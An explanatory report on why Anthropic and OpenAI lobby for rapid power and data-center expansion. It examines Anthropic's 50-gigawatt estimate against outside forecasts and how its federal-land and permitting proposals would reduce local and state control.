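# Why safety-focused AI developers push for rapid energy and data center expansion, and what it means for AI safety advocates

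## Which AI companies ask for more power, and who opposes the building

Anthropic and OpenAI are American companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Early on, both warned that AI could do great harm and promised to develop it safely. Both now ask the US government to speed up the construction of power plants, transmission lines and data centers, the buildings full of computers on which AI runs. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, is the clearer case. In *Making AI systems you can rely on*, its description of itself, Anthropic warns that AI could bring "unprecedented risks to humanity". In March 2025 it urged the White House to aim for 50 gigawatts of new power for AI, and that November it announced $50 billion of its own data centers.

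It seems odd for an AI company that considers the technology dangerous to ask for more electricity, because electricity limits how much AI anyone can make and run. Fortune's *Big Tech will spend nearly $700 billion on AI this year* (May 2026) pointed to this tension when it described Anthropic, "a company known for emphasizing AI safety", turning to Elon Musk for computing power after he had accused it of hating Western civilization. Anthropic argues that a successful developer with high safety standards can lead its rivals to adopt the same standards. Many Americans oppose having data centers near them, mostly for reasons unrelated to AI catastrophe. People outside the companies who do worry about catastrophe have to decide whether to treat these opponents as allies.

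### What a data center does, and how much power it takes

A data center houses thousands of computers and the equipment that powers and cools them. AI companies use data centers to train models and to run them. In training, the developer feeds a model vast amounts of text and other data and repeatedly adjusts billions of its internal numbers to improve its outputs. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, can occupy a huge number of chips for weeks or months. Running a finished model for users is called inference. Each request uses a little electricity, and the total grows with the number of users and the difficulty of their requests.

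A simple text query now typically uses less electricity than a television running for the same length of time, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, a 2026 study by the International Energy Agency. Generating video, reasoning at length, or carrying out a task autonomously can take hundreds or thousands of times more. The energy needed for any given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year, but AI-focused data centers still used 50% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024.

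The companies also have reason not to wait for efficiency gains, because more electricity lets them train more capable models and get better results from the ones they already have. Anthropic explained in *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, a July 2025 response to White House policy, that AI development follows "scaling laws," under which a system's capability depends on the amount of computing, energy and data used to train it. The newest models at the time also did better on a task when they had more computing available during inference.

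People mix up two units that are common in this debate. A gigawatt (GW), a billion watts, measures capacity, the power that a site can draw or a plant can supply at one moment. A terawatt-hour (TWh) measures energy used over time. A data center that drew one gigawatt for all 8,760 hours of a year would use 8.76 TWh. By the same arithmetic, the 485 TWh that the IEA counts for all the world's data centers in 2025 comes to an average draw of about 55 GW, and the 950 TWh it projects for 2030 comes to about 108 GW. The gigawatt figures in press releases are maximums, and real sites use less, partly because operators add servers gradually and often ask for a bigger grid connection than they need at first.

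OpenAI's rule of thumb is that one gigawatt roughly powers a small American city, and its *Electrons Are Destiny* (2025) puts total US generating capacity at 1,251 GW. Data centers are still a small part of world electricity demand, and the IEA projects that they will account for only around 3% of it in 2030. They make up a much larger share of the growth in demand, and that growth obliges utilities to build. In the United States, they accounted for about half of the increase in electricity consumption in 2025, according to the IEA's *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand*. Their demand is also concentrated in a few places. By 2027, a single rack of AI servers, the size of a large refrigerator, could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households.

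### What makes a developer "safety-focused"

A safety-focused developer is a company that builds advanced AI and says it was founded partly to reduce AI's dangers. The term does not imply that the company's models are safe or that it always puts safety ahead of its other aims.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Delaware law lets the directors of such a company balance stockholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company's conduct affects. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* gives the company's purpose as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) compared the company's incorporation documents and found that the first version, from 2021, referred instead to humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement".

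Neither wording mentions danger; only the word "responsible" hints at it. The law lets the directors put the public purpose ahead of profit in a given case. Anthropic uses stronger language in its published values, where it calls itself "a safety-first company" and says it wants to set off a "race to the top" in which developers must compete to build the safest and most secure systems. That ambition already affects how much electricity the company needs, since one that cannot keep up with its rivals is poorly placed to set their standards.

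OpenAI made the same connection years earlier, in its 2018 charter. Its stated mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence, which it defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, benefits everyone. It committed to the research needed to make such systems safe. It worried about a late-stage race that left no time for precautions, and promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building such systems first, and to start helping it. But it also held that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because advocacy alone would not be enough, and it expected to need substantial resources.

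OpenAI has since backed away from some of these commitments. Catherina Gioino (2026) reported that it removed the safety language from its mission statement when it restructured as a for-profit company. In *Our principles*, its chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), listed five principles but did not repeat the promise to stop competing, though he expected that developers would at times have to work together on serious safety problems "before proceeding further". He also called for "huge amounts of AI infrastructure" to bring prosperity by making AI cheap and plentiful for everyone. OpenAI's founding documents fit the definition of a safety-focused developer better than its recent ones do.

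Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, only partly fits the category of safety-focused developers. It has its own framework for managing severe risks, but its parent company was not founded for that purpose. In *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026), Google asked for federal permitting reform and a grid-building effort that it compared to Eisenhower's highway program. Safe Superintelligence, a startup founded in 2024, fits the category more closely. In its founding statement, it committed to "one goal and one product", a safe AI far more capable than people, and made no request for power. It is still acquiring more computing. A July 2026 agreement with the chipmaker Nvidia will raise its supply by an "order of magnitude", according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia’s Vera Rubin platform* (2026). The research firm FutureSearch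 found that the startup has disclosed neither its power consumption nor its data center sites.

### Anthropic's position, from March 2025

On March 6, 2025, Anthropic wrote to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which was collecting ideas for a national AI plan, to warn about the risks of AI and ask for more electricity to develop it. Anthropic (2025) predicted that "powerful AI" could arrive as soon as late 2026 or 2027, meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and can work alone for days or weeks, which it described as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". It reported that its latest model had made "concerning improvements" in its capacity to support aspects of biological weapons development, and it asked the government to build up its ability to test such systems. It also asked for a national target of 50 additional gigawatts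 dedicated to AI by 2027, with quicker permits and transmission approvals to meet it.

So a later change of mind does not explain Anthropic's request for power. Anthropic mainly argued that without enough electricity in the United States, American developers might have to move operations abroad or postpone important research, and that moving abroad would expose their technology to theft or coercion by foreign powers. In a short public summary of the letter, it gave a plainer reason, which was to stay "at the leading edge of AI development".

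In July 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, joined President Trump and Senator Dave McCormick at the first Pennsylvania Energy and Innovation Summit, at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. In a statement for the summit, Anthropic called energy "central to winning the AI race" and argued that whichever country controls the energy to train and run frontier models will shape innovation, economic competition and democratic values. It gave the university $2 million, half for research on using AI to manage the electric grid and half for a program that teaches cybersecurity to schoolchildren, and promised further work on reducing environmental harm. The statement contains nothing about catastrophic risk, although Anthropic thinks AI might go badly wrong.

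The same month, Anthropic published *Build AI in America*, a report on how the federal government could speed up the construction of data centers and their power supply. When the White House released its AI Action Plan shortly afterwards, Anthropic applauded the commitment to faster permitting and pointed to its own efforts in the March letter, at the summit and in the report. But it wanted more rules for the most advanced models than the administration was offering. It favored a national requirement that leading developers report publicly on how they test for and manage catastrophic risks, and regretted that the plan did not do more about this. It also opposed stopping states from passing such laws if the federal government failed to act, and objected to letting Nvidia sell a powerful AI chip, the H20, to China.

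On November 12, 2025, Anthropic, which until then had been asking others to build, announced that it would invest $50 billion in computing infrastructure, including data centers in Texas and New York, with London-based Fluidstack. It expected the projects to create about 800 permanent jobs and 2,400 construction jobs. Matt O'Brien (2025) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic says new $50B investment in data centers*, that the company did not disclose the exact sites or the source of their electricity. Anthropic said it needed this scale to meet customers' demand for Claude and keep its research "at the frontier". In 2026, it promised to cover electricity price increases caused by its data centers and again asked the government to speed up permitting, transmission and grid connection, according to Jowi Morales in *Anthropic promises to pay for electricity price increases*.

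By the time of Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI had taken on more than $1 trillion in infrastructure obligations, twenty times Anthropic's figure. Two weeks earlier, in *Seizing the AI opportunity* (2025), OpenAI had called for a national project to build 100 GW of new energy capacity every year, arguing that China added 429 GW in 2024 and the United States only 51. That target isn't directly comparable to Anthropic's 50 GW, which was a total to reach by 2027 and covered power for AI alone. OpenAI (2025) explained in its letter to the White House that its annual figure also allowed for ordinary growth in demand and the replacement of retiring plants.

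### Data center opponents and safety advocates

Data center opponents are the residents, environmental groups, consumer groups and politicians who try to stop, delay or restrict these projects. Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026) lists their main complaints as higher electricity bills, heavy water use, noise from cooling systems and environmental damage. Opponents come from both parties, and in a May 2026 Gallup survey 71% of Americans opposed construction in their own community. *America's data center backlash is bipartisan* (Teirstein and Yoder, 2026) describes Texas Governor Greg Abbott, a firm Trump supporter in a state known for welcoming developers, urging his legislature to regulate the industry aggressively.

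Safety advocates are people and groups outside the companies who work for rules or research to prevent severe harm from AI, such as help with biological weapons or the loss of human control over very capable systems. Most of their requests are about how developers test models, who checks the results, and what happens when a test goes badly, and they care far less about where the computers are located.

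The case for an alliance between AI safety advocates and data center opponents starts from the premise that more capable AI requires more electricity. If it does, blocking a data center withholds some of what developers need. Anthropic told the White House that a power shortage might force developers to postpone research, which people who want AI to advance more slowly will see as an argument for the shortage. Investors also take the opposition seriously. The Week's *Will the data center backlash halt AI’s advance?* cites a note from the investment bank Jefferies that canceled projects are "sapping confidence", and a warning that continued opposition could become a financial liability for AI companies by restricting their computing power. Some opponents are already worried about AI itself, and fighting a data center may seem to them the only tangible way to register that alarm, according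 to Schneier on Security's *AI Data Centers and the Concentration of Wealth*.

Yet local opponents and AI safety advocates want different things. If a developer paid every cost it imposes on the grid, cooled its servers without local water and moved the site fifty miles away, most of the neighbors' grievances would be gone, but the model developed there would be just as dangerous. A law from Congress requiring independent testing of every frontier model would be a major win for safety advocates, but it wouldn't lower anyone's electricity bill. Blocking a site can also move the work elsewhere, possibly to a country with weaker oversight, which is the outcome Anthropic says it fears.

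Local campaigns also don't reliably stop the projects that matter most for frontier AI. According to *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* (2026), an essay on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, they work best against speculative proposals that might never have gone ahead anyway, while well-funded projects at an advanced stage tend to proceed. In Saline Township, Michigan, a community of 3,000, officials voted to reject a data center backed by OpenAI and the software company Oracle, but the developers sued and forced a settlement that let it go ahead.

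People sympathetic to AI safety also have reservations about joining the backlash. The blogger Andy Masley, who calls his opinions "not-super-confident", thinks the backlash is at best a chance to invite many more people to think seriously about AI, and doubts that it will do much for safety by itself. He also objects to the "goofy statistics" behind much of it, and argues that safety advocates should not repeat them to help their cause.

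## How the 50-gigawatt estimate was made

Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (2025) starts its estimate with a single training run. Anthropic expected to train one model in a 2 GW data center in 2027 and one in a 5 GW data center in 2028. It assumed that "a handful" of American companies would compete at that level and estimated that frontier training would need 20 to 25 GW in total by 2028, or 5 GW each for four or five companies. It then cited a common expectation that inference would use roughly as much power as training, or more. Doubling 20 to 25 GW gives 40 to 50 GW, so the paper's figure of "at least 50 gigawatts" follows only if there are five such companies or inference uses more power than training.

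In its March letter, Anthropic asked for 50 additional gigawatts by 2027. By July, the figure had become a total for 2028. The extra year mattered more than the switch to a total, which made little difference because the starting point was so small. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* (McGeady, Majkut and colleagues, 2025) puts US AI data centers at about 4 GW in 2024.

Anthropic described 50 GW as what the United States would need "to sustain its AI leadership", and warned that the country was not on track to supply it. That makes the figure closer to a target than to a prediction of what companies will build. If the United States has only 35 GW in 2028, Anthropic could still say that the country needed 50.

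### What the outside forecasts measure

Anthropic checked its figure against three outside forecasts for 2028. All of them are higher than 50 GW, but they count different things.

The semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis forecast 56 GW for AI in the United States, out of about 80 GW worldwide. *AI Datacenter Energy Dilemma* (Patel, Nishball and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2024) describes the firm's method, which combined a database of more than 3,500 North American data centers with estimates of how many AI chips manufacturers would ship and how much power the chips would need. The forecast measures "critical IT power", the capacity available to computers and network equipment, excluding cooling. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) normally adds 20% to the computers' power for sites run by the biggest cloud companies, and 40% for others, to estimate the power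 needed by the whole facility. On that basis, 56 GW of critical IT power would require 67 to 78 GW for whole facilities.

RAND, a policy research organization, forecast how much power AI data centers would need worldwide if the supply of AI chips keeps growing exponentially. RAND's *How Much Power Will AI Systems Need?* (2025) gives 68 GW by 2027 and 327 GW by 2030. Anthropic cites 117 GW for 2028, which fits a steady rate of growth between the two. Anthropic noted that the United States accounts for almost half of the world's data center power use, and half of 117 GW is about 58 GW.

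Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (Berkeley Lab), a US government laboratory, gave a range of 74 to 132 GW for all US data centers in 2028, including those that do no AI work. In *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, Shehabi, Smith and colleagues (2024) estimated how many servers would be running, how much electricity each would use and how much cooling they would need. This gave a total of 325 to 580 TWh for the year, an average draw of 37 to 66 GW. They then assumed that data centers use half of their capacity on average, which doubles the range to 74 to 132 GW.

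The result depends heavily on this utilization rate. If data centers used 80% of their capacity, the same amount of electricity would require only 46 to 83 GW of capacity. The low end of that range, which covers every data center in the country, would be below the 50 GW Anthropic wanted for AI alone. Anthropic wrote that data centers "will operate using 74-132GW" and did not mention the 50% assumption.

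AI data centers with 50 GW of capacity would use 438 TWh of electricity a year at full power, about 350 TWh at 80% utilization, and 219 TWh at 50%. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), a June 2026 update of the Berkeley Lab study, estimated that US data centers used 192 TWh in 2024, or 4.7% of the country's electricity, which implies a national total of about 4,100 TWh. At 50% utilization, Anthropic's 50 GW would use more electricity than all US data centers did in 2024, equal to about 5% of the national total. At 80%, it would use the equivalent of about 9%.

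### Whether the assumptions hold

The 5 GW training run in 2028 is the hardest part of the estimate to defend. Anthropic wrote that leading developers and other experts expected runs of that size between 2028 and 2030, and it used the earliest of those years in its own projection. One of its sources, the think tank Institute for Progress, projected clusters of about 5 GW by 2030, though it also mentioned a reported plan by Microsoft and OpenAI for one of up to 5 GW as soon as 2028. RAND had a lower forecast for 2028, expecting training to demand up to 1 GW in a single location by then and 8 GW by 2030, according to TweakTown's *Future AI data center capacity could require 10 gigawatts by 2025*.

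The historical trend also suggests a date about two years later than Anthropic's projection. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI computing, found that the power demand of frontier training runs had grown 2.2-fold a year, with the largest runs exceeding 100 megawatts (0.1 GW) by 2025. At that rate, demand would grow from 100 megawatts to about 1 GW in three years and about 5 GW in five.

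Anthropic also assumed that each training run would take place at one site. The Institute for Progress expected the largest clusters to spread over several campuses because delivering gigawatts to one place is difficult, and noted that Google had already trained Gemini Ultra across multiple data centers. Spreading out a run doesn't reduce the electricity it needs, and delays in sending data between distant sites make training harder. But a developer that can draw on several parts of the grid has less need for the special federal help with giant sites that Anthropic used the estimate to argue for.

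The estimate depends heavily on a guess about the number of competitors. Each additional company adds 5 GW for training, or 10 GW in total if inference uses as much power as training. The Institute for Progress counted about seven companies that released a frontier model in 2023, but expected rising costs to leave only a handful at the frontier. Adding training and inference together may also count some hardware twice, since a company can use the same chips to serve customers once a training run ends.

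Inference will probably need a larger share of the power than Anthropic's arithmetic implies. Smith and colleagues, using industry data, estimate that training accounted for about 35% of the power drawn by AI servers in 2024 and expect that share to fall to roughly 20% by 2030. A steady decline would bring it to 25% in 2028. At that share, the 20 to 25 GW that Anthropic projected for training would imply a total of 80 to 100 GW, while its projected total of 50 GW would include only 12 or 13 GW for training. The 50 GW total could therefore be accurate even if no company trains a model with 5 GW in 2028.

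Efficiency gains are unlikely to stop this growth in power demand. Epoch AI found that the computing used in frontier training had grown four- to fivefold a year. Power demand grew more slowly because hardware became more efficient and training runs got longer, so the 2.2-fold trend already includes those savings. The Institute for Progress calculated that longer training and better use of each chip could shrink the required cluster by at most a factor of 11, which would offset only 18 months of growth.

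Anthropic had an obvious interest in a high number, because it needs the power and wanted the government to help supply it. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact* (2026) warns that forecasting too much demand can lead to costly overinvestment and higher bills for ratepayers, while forecasting too little raises the risk of blackouts. Still, Anthropic's total doesn't look inflated compared with those of forecasters with less at stake. Bloom Energy, which sells equipment for generating power at data centers, made a much higher forecast of about 150 GW for all US data centers by 2028, according to Semafor's *US data center load set to double by 2028, report finds* (2026).

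### How 50 GW looks in late 2026

The 50 GW estimate for the whole US AI industry in 2028 now looks about right, and is more likely low than high. Smith and colleagues expect US data centers to use 464 TWh that year, which requires about 106 GW of grid connections at 50% utilization. They project that AI servers alone, without their cooling, will use 55% of data center electricity in 2030. If the share is about half in 2028, AI servers would account for about 53 GW.

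This calculation still depends on the 50% utilization rate, which Smith and colleagues say is not well documented. They also caution that a data center with a 1 GW connection doesn't necessarily require 1 GW of new power plants. In one of their scenarios, AI servers are used more heavily and draw more power while idle, which raises electricity use in 2030 by more than 20% without increasing the capacity needed.

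Other forecasters have also raised their estimates. In February 2026 the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a nonprofit research group, projected that data centers would use 9% to 17% of US electricity by 2030, about 60% more than it had expected two years earlier (Marshall, 2026, *Data centers’ share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030*). EPRI starts from existing and announced construction projects, whereas Berkeley Lab starts from equipment shipments (Mytton, *AI data center energy in 2026*), so their rough agreement is some evidence for both estimates. Rhodium Group's *The Impacts of Rising Electricity Demand from Data Centers on US Energy* (2026) projects that data centers will use 10% of US generation in 2030 in its main case and 14% if demand grows faster, both within EPRI's range.

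In early 2025, the International Energy Agency projected that US data centers would use about 430 TWh in 2030, less than Smith and colleagues now expect for 2028. On that projection, with the same assumptions about utilization and AI's share, AI would reach roughly 50 GW only around 2030. Smith and colleagues attribute the gap to different assumptions about how many servers and AI chips will ship, and their data are more recent.

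Estimates of existing capacity vary almost as much as the forecasts. In August 2025, EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence*, a paper written with Epoch AI, put US AI capacity at around 5 GW and said it could pass 50 GW by 2030, according to Modern Power Systems. Epoch AI has since estimated that all the AI chips sold worldwide as of 2025 would need about 30 GW. It multiplied the number of chips by their rated power, then by 2.5 to cover servers, networking, cooling and other equipment. The chips in the United States would need 15 GW if they make up half of the total, or 21 GW if they make up 70%, as in the SemiAnalysis forecast. Some of them may not be running yet, since McGeady and colleagues found that the largest cloud companies couldn't get enough electricity for the chips they already had.

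US capacity was between 15 and 21 GW in 2025 and would have to grow by a third to a half each year to reach 50 GW in 2028. The power needs of leading AI supercomputers have recently grown faster than that, doubling every 13 months according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). SemiAnalysis now expects the United States to add 21 GW of data centers in 2026 and 84 GW in 2030. Even if construction stayed at the 2026 pace, it would add 63 GW in three years, though some of that would serve computing other than AI.

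Delays are the main reason to doubt that the country will reach 50 GW on time. OpenAI's $500 billion data center program, Stargate, should exceed 9 GW by 2029, but only 0.3 GW was operating in April 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*.

### Comparing gigawatts with China and with OpenAI

To show how far the United States might fall behind, Anthropic pointed out that China added more than 400 GW of generating capacity in 2024, roughly ten times as much as the United States. These figures are for rated capacity, the most a plant can produce. Much of China's addition was solar and wind, and Anthropic's source for the Chinese figure is a report on China's record year for both. Solar and wind average well below their rated capacity because their output depends on daylight and weather.

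Grid operators make a similar adjustment when they plan for the hours of highest demand. PJM, the largest US grid operator, counts on 95% of a nuclear plant's rated capacity at those times, 84% for coal and 78% for gas, but only 34% for onshore wind and 13% for solar, according to McGeady and colleagues. At those percentages, 400 GW of solar would count for about as much as 67 GW of gas. PJM's percentages apply to its own region, so they give only a rough idea of China's position.

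This shrinks China's lead in gigawatts, but it may not change the ratio much, because most new American capacity is also solar and wind. The Institute for Progress found a similar ratio over a longer period. China has added an average of 50 GW of generation a year since 2010, while the United States is forecast to add about 5 GW a year.

The comparison is also a poor guide to AI, since China's new plants serve its entire economy and its AI developers are short of chips. Patel and colleagues thought China would probably lead in building gigawatt-scale data centers if it could, and emphasized the US export controls that keep it from buying advanced chips. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia at 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

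OpenAI made the same comparison with China when it called for 100 GW of new energy capacity every year. That rate would add 300 GW from 2026 through 2028, six times Anthropic's total, but for the whole economy rather than just AI. Smith and colleagues' figures imply that data centers will account for about a third of the growth in US electricity use between 2024 and 2030. A third of OpenAI's 300 GW would give data centers 100 GW, and AI would get only part of that. The amount AI companies could rely on would depend on what utilities built, since by PJM's percentages 100 GW of gas plants provides 78 GW at peak demand and 100 GW of solar provides 13 GW.

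## What the companies asked government to do, and how it would limit local and state control

Anthropic and OpenAI both blame slow government approvals for much of the country's power shortage. In *Build AI in America*, published on July 21, 2025, Anthropic expected a gigawatt-scale data center to take up to two years to build. A site meant to open in 2028 would therefore need its permits by 2026, and many of those permits take that long or longer to get. Anthropic proposed that the federal government speed up its own decisions and take over some that now belong to counties, states and utilities. It thought the executive branch could do this under existing law, although several of the paper's options would need a vote in Congress.

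A new AI site requires a data center, power plants and transmission lines, each of which can need land-use and environmental permits from federal, state and local authorities. Anthropic considered state and local zoning especially burdensome, because it can take years and is one of the most common reasons energy projects fail. State utility commissions generally have to approve transmission lines too, and new lines have taken more than ten years on average since 2005. Utilities then have to connect new power plants to the grid, which typically takes another four to six years.

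Some of this delay comes from giving residents a say. Zoning boards usually hold public hearings, local officials can reject a project over noise, traffic or water, and voters can replace officials who ignore them. A small community has much less influence over a federal agency.

### Building on federal land

The Anthropic proposal that matters most for residents was to let developers build on federal land. The Defense and Energy departments would lease sites in the western states for data centers. Developers would get power from nearby land run by the Bureau of Land Management (BLM), the Interior Department agency that manages much of the federal land in the West. According to Anthropic, a project on a federal site needs no state or local land-use permit and avoids other state-law restrictions. Anthropic described this as effectively "swapping out" zoning permits for review under the National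 Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which the federal government can speed up.

This is a poor exchange for neighbors. NEPA requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their decisions, but it doesn't require them to reject harmful projects. Opponents can sue over a faulty study, but if they win, the court usually just orders the agency to redo it. Anthropic noted that a Supreme Court ruling in May 2025 had helped restore agencies' discretion over how much a review covers. Residents near a federal site would therefore get a study, which they might not get for a project on private land, but lose the chance for their county to reject the project.

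Anthropic wanted federal land to be an option alongside private land, so a developer could pick whichever was easier. That could weaken even counties with no federal site, because a company that can move to a military base elsewhere has less reason to accept a county's conditions on noise or water.

Anthropic asked the government to choose sites that would spare surrounding communities. It preferred land with clean air and some past development, and without wetlands, endangered species or cultural sites. If federal officials followed this advice, few people would live close enough to be harmed much. But Anthropic wanted officials to choose sites in partnership with industry, with advice from utilities, and it proposed no formal role for residents or local governments.

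### Shorter environmental reviews

Moving a project to federal land only saves time if the NEPA review is quick, and these reviews can take years. Anthropic suggested that the government study the general environmental effects of AI data centers before choosing any sites, then reuse that study for each site it picked. It said agencies could also use earlier reviews of particular projects and places, such as a 2024 review of a planned data center at Naval Air Station Lemoore in California and a BLM study of solar power covering more than 30 million acres.

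A general study done in advance can estimate how much water a typical data center uses, but it can't show what will happen to a particular town's wells. Anthropic wrote that the advance study could meet NEPA's requirements for a later site "partially or fully". If it met them fully, neighbors might never see a study of their own area, though Anthropic's suggested timetable leaves room for extra work on individual sites where the law requires it.

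Agencies can also adopt "categorical exclusions", which waive further review for kinds of projects that don't normally have significant effects. Anthropic pointed to an Air Force exclusion for projects similar to ones that earlier reviews had found harmless in a similar setting, and suggested that the Bureau of Land Management (BLM) use it to approve geothermal plants. These plants often go through two reviews, one when BLM leases the land and another before construction. Anthropic wanted to combine the reviews, which would save time but give neighbors one fewer chance to object.

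Anthropic also wanted agencies to write national security exemptions into their NEPA rules for projects such as large AI training sites. These would be broader than the existing exception for emergencies, though Anthropic described them as a way to speed up reviews, not avoid them. It went further and suggested that the administration ask Congress for a narrow NEPA exemption for AI data centers on federal sites, modeled on a law that exempted some chip factories. A data center with that exemption would not need a zoning permit or the federal review that was supposed to replace it.

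### Air pollution, wildlife and wetlands

State agencies issue most air pollution permits under the federal Clean Air Act, and Anthropic expected them to keep doing so for data centers on federal land. It mainly wanted the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to help them work faster. But it also suggested exploring an exemption in the Act for federal contracts, loans and grants, which it thought might cover data centers on leased federal land. That seems doubtful, because the provision it cites doesn't mention air permits. The provision lets the President waive the rules in one section of the Act, which mainly stop the government from doing business with convicted polluters.

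Anthropic's suggestion for endangered species has a firmer legal basis. Federal agencies must consult wildlife officials before approving a project that might harm a protected species. After that consultation, the Endangered Species Act allows an exemption if the Secretary of Defense finds that national security requires one. Residents could still learn from the consultation how the project would affect local wildlife, but they couldn't count on the law to stop the project. Anthropic found no national security exemption that clearly applied to the laws protecting wetlands and historic sites, and advised the government to choose sites where these laws would cause little delay.

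Two proposals in the second half of *Build AI in America* would also affect people who live near data centers on private land. Anthropic asked the EPA to explore letting states add national security exemptions to their permit rules for new sources of air pollution. It also wanted the EPA to make it easier for data centers to run their backup generators outside emergencies when this would help a project connect to the grid. Backup generators are usually diesel, so neighbors could get more noise and exhaust from a site they had already agreed to.

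### Approving transmission lines without the states

American companies built 55 miles of high-voltage transmission lines in 2023, compared with an average of 1,700 miles a year from 2010 to 2014. Anthropic blamed much of this on state approvals. According to its report, a line that crosses only federal land doesn't need state or local approval, and the Bureau of Land Management has large areas of land within 15 miles of existing or planned lines.

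For other routes, Anthropic proposed using section 1222 of the Energy Policy Act of 2005, which allows the Energy Department to plan, build or own lines in partnership with private developers. States generally can't regulate the federal government unless Congress allows it. Anthropic cited the department's 2016 legal analysis to argue that Congress had not allowed it here, so the department could approve these lines in place of state regulators. Section 1222 is available only where the Western and Southwestern Power Administrations, two federal power agencies, operate, but Anthropic found similar powers in the 2021 infrastructure law.

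Landowners along such a route would keep the NEPA review but lose the state proceeding where they could ask for a different path or argue that the line isn't needed. Anthropic also suggested that the department publicly invite competing proposals, which would let it examine their effects on the public. Anthropic expected to need only short lines of several dozen miles, each within a single state.

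Anthropic argued that federal approval would also help protect ratepayers, because the government could make developers pay for the lines. It presented this as an option for officials and didn't make it a condition of approval. Some of its other proposals could leave taxpayers covering part of the losses if the AI boom ended early. It wanted the government to guarantee loans to manufacturers of transformers and circuit breakers, who are wary of expanding because AI's demand for power might fade. It also proposed guaranteed government purchases of grid equipment when prices fell below a certain level.

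As a longer-term measure, Anthropic wanted the Energy Department to designate areas with many new data centers as National Interest Electric Transmission Corridors, where the department has extra powers to speed up permits at every level of government. It suggested that Congress could confirm the department's authority to step in when a state's permitting process ignores a project's national security benefits to other states. The department must complete long studies before it can designate a corridor, so Anthropic didn't expect any to help by 2028.

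### Requiring utilities to connect AI sites

A developer could avoid the grid by putting all of its power plants next to the data center, but Anthropic thought this would be difficult for a 5 GW site by 2028. Even the largest American nuclear plants produce only about 4 to 4.5 GW. Anthropic wanted utilities to connect new power plants in two to three years instead of four to six. Utilities could, for example, let data centers connect sooner if the data centers agreed to use less power on days of peak demand. They could also auction places in the queue and compensate those who gave theirs up, or review projects important to national security first.

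If all of this failed, Anthropic thought the government might have to require utilities to connect a site. Section 101 of the Defense Production Act lets the President prioritize defense needs in the market for goods and services, and Anthropic argued that this includes connecting to the grid. Anthropic would support using this power only if a frontier training site needed the connection and could not get it otherwise. The Energy Secretary could also order temporary connections under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which covers emergencies caused by a sudden increase in electricity demand. The secretary would have to renew such an order every 90 days, so it is poorly suited to a data center that will run for years.

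Residents have little say over these connections today, so an order would mostly take authority away from the utility. It could also hurt other developers waiting in the queue, including those building power plants for ordinary customers.

### One site by two routes

Suppose a developer wants to build a 1 GW data center in a western county, with a gas plant 30 miles away and a transmission line between them. The table compares building everything on private land under the usual rules with building on federal land under Anthropic's proposals. State laws vary, so the private-land column describes a typical case.

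| Decision | On private land | On federal land, under Anthropic's proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Data center site | County officials decide. Neighbors can speak at a hearing, and the county can refuse. | The Defense or Energy Department chooses the site and leases it. The county has no vote. |
| Environmental review | NEPA applies only if the project needs a federal permit or federal money. Some states have their own reviews. | NEPA applies unless Congress grants an exemption. Neighbors can comment if the agency invites them to, and can sue over a faulty review. |
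| Gas plant site | The county or state decides. Neighbors can object again. | BLM leases the land and reviews the plant. |
| Air permits | The state agency usually decides, and neighbors can comment. | The same, unless officials find an exemption that applies. |
| Endangered species | Federal wildlife officials take part if the project needs a federal permit or threatens a protected species. | The leasing agency consults wildlife officials. A national security exemption could follow. |
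| Wetlands and historic sites | The Army Corps of Engineers handles wetlands permits. Federal historic review applies if the project needs a federal permit or money. | The same laws apply, but the government tries to choose a site where they cause little delay. |
| Transmission line | The state utility commission decides. Landowners can argue against the route. | BLM decides if the line stays on federal land. Otherwise the Energy Department can approve it as a partner. |
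| Grid connection | The utility decides. Neighbors have little say. | The utility decides, unless the federal government orders it to connect the site. |

On private land, a neighbor can ask local or state officials to reject the data center, the gas plant or the power line, and any one refusal could stop the project or force the developer to change it. On federal land, the federal government makes all three decisions. The gas plant would still need a state air permit, which would be the neighbor's best remaining chance to influence state officials. A lawsuit over the NEPA review could also delay the project, perhaps enough to make the developer choose another site.

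The neighbor would also have less time to organize. In an appendix, Anthropic gave target dates for federal sites, which it said were not forecasts. The government would choose sites and developers by December 2025, then finish both its general study of data centers and any further NEPA work on each site by June 2026. A resident who first heard of the project when the government announced its choice would have about six months before the last NEPA decision on the data center and the transmission line. The review of the gas plant could run until late 2026.

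The same appendix explains why Anthropic cared so much about connecting to the grid. The company hoped to finish the data centers, solar plants and transmission lines by early 2028, but didn't expect new gas and geothermal plants until late that year. A data center that opened on time would need either solar power with batteries or grid electricity for most of its first year.

### The limits Anthropic set

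Anthropic presented its proposals as options and admitted that some would be difficult, costly or appropriate only as a last resort. It wanted policymakers to know about all of them, "even those that are not easy to take". This caution applies mostly to the strongest measures, such as forcing a utility to connect a site. Anthropic recommended leasing federal land and speeding up NEPA reviews more directly, and put them at the top of its list.

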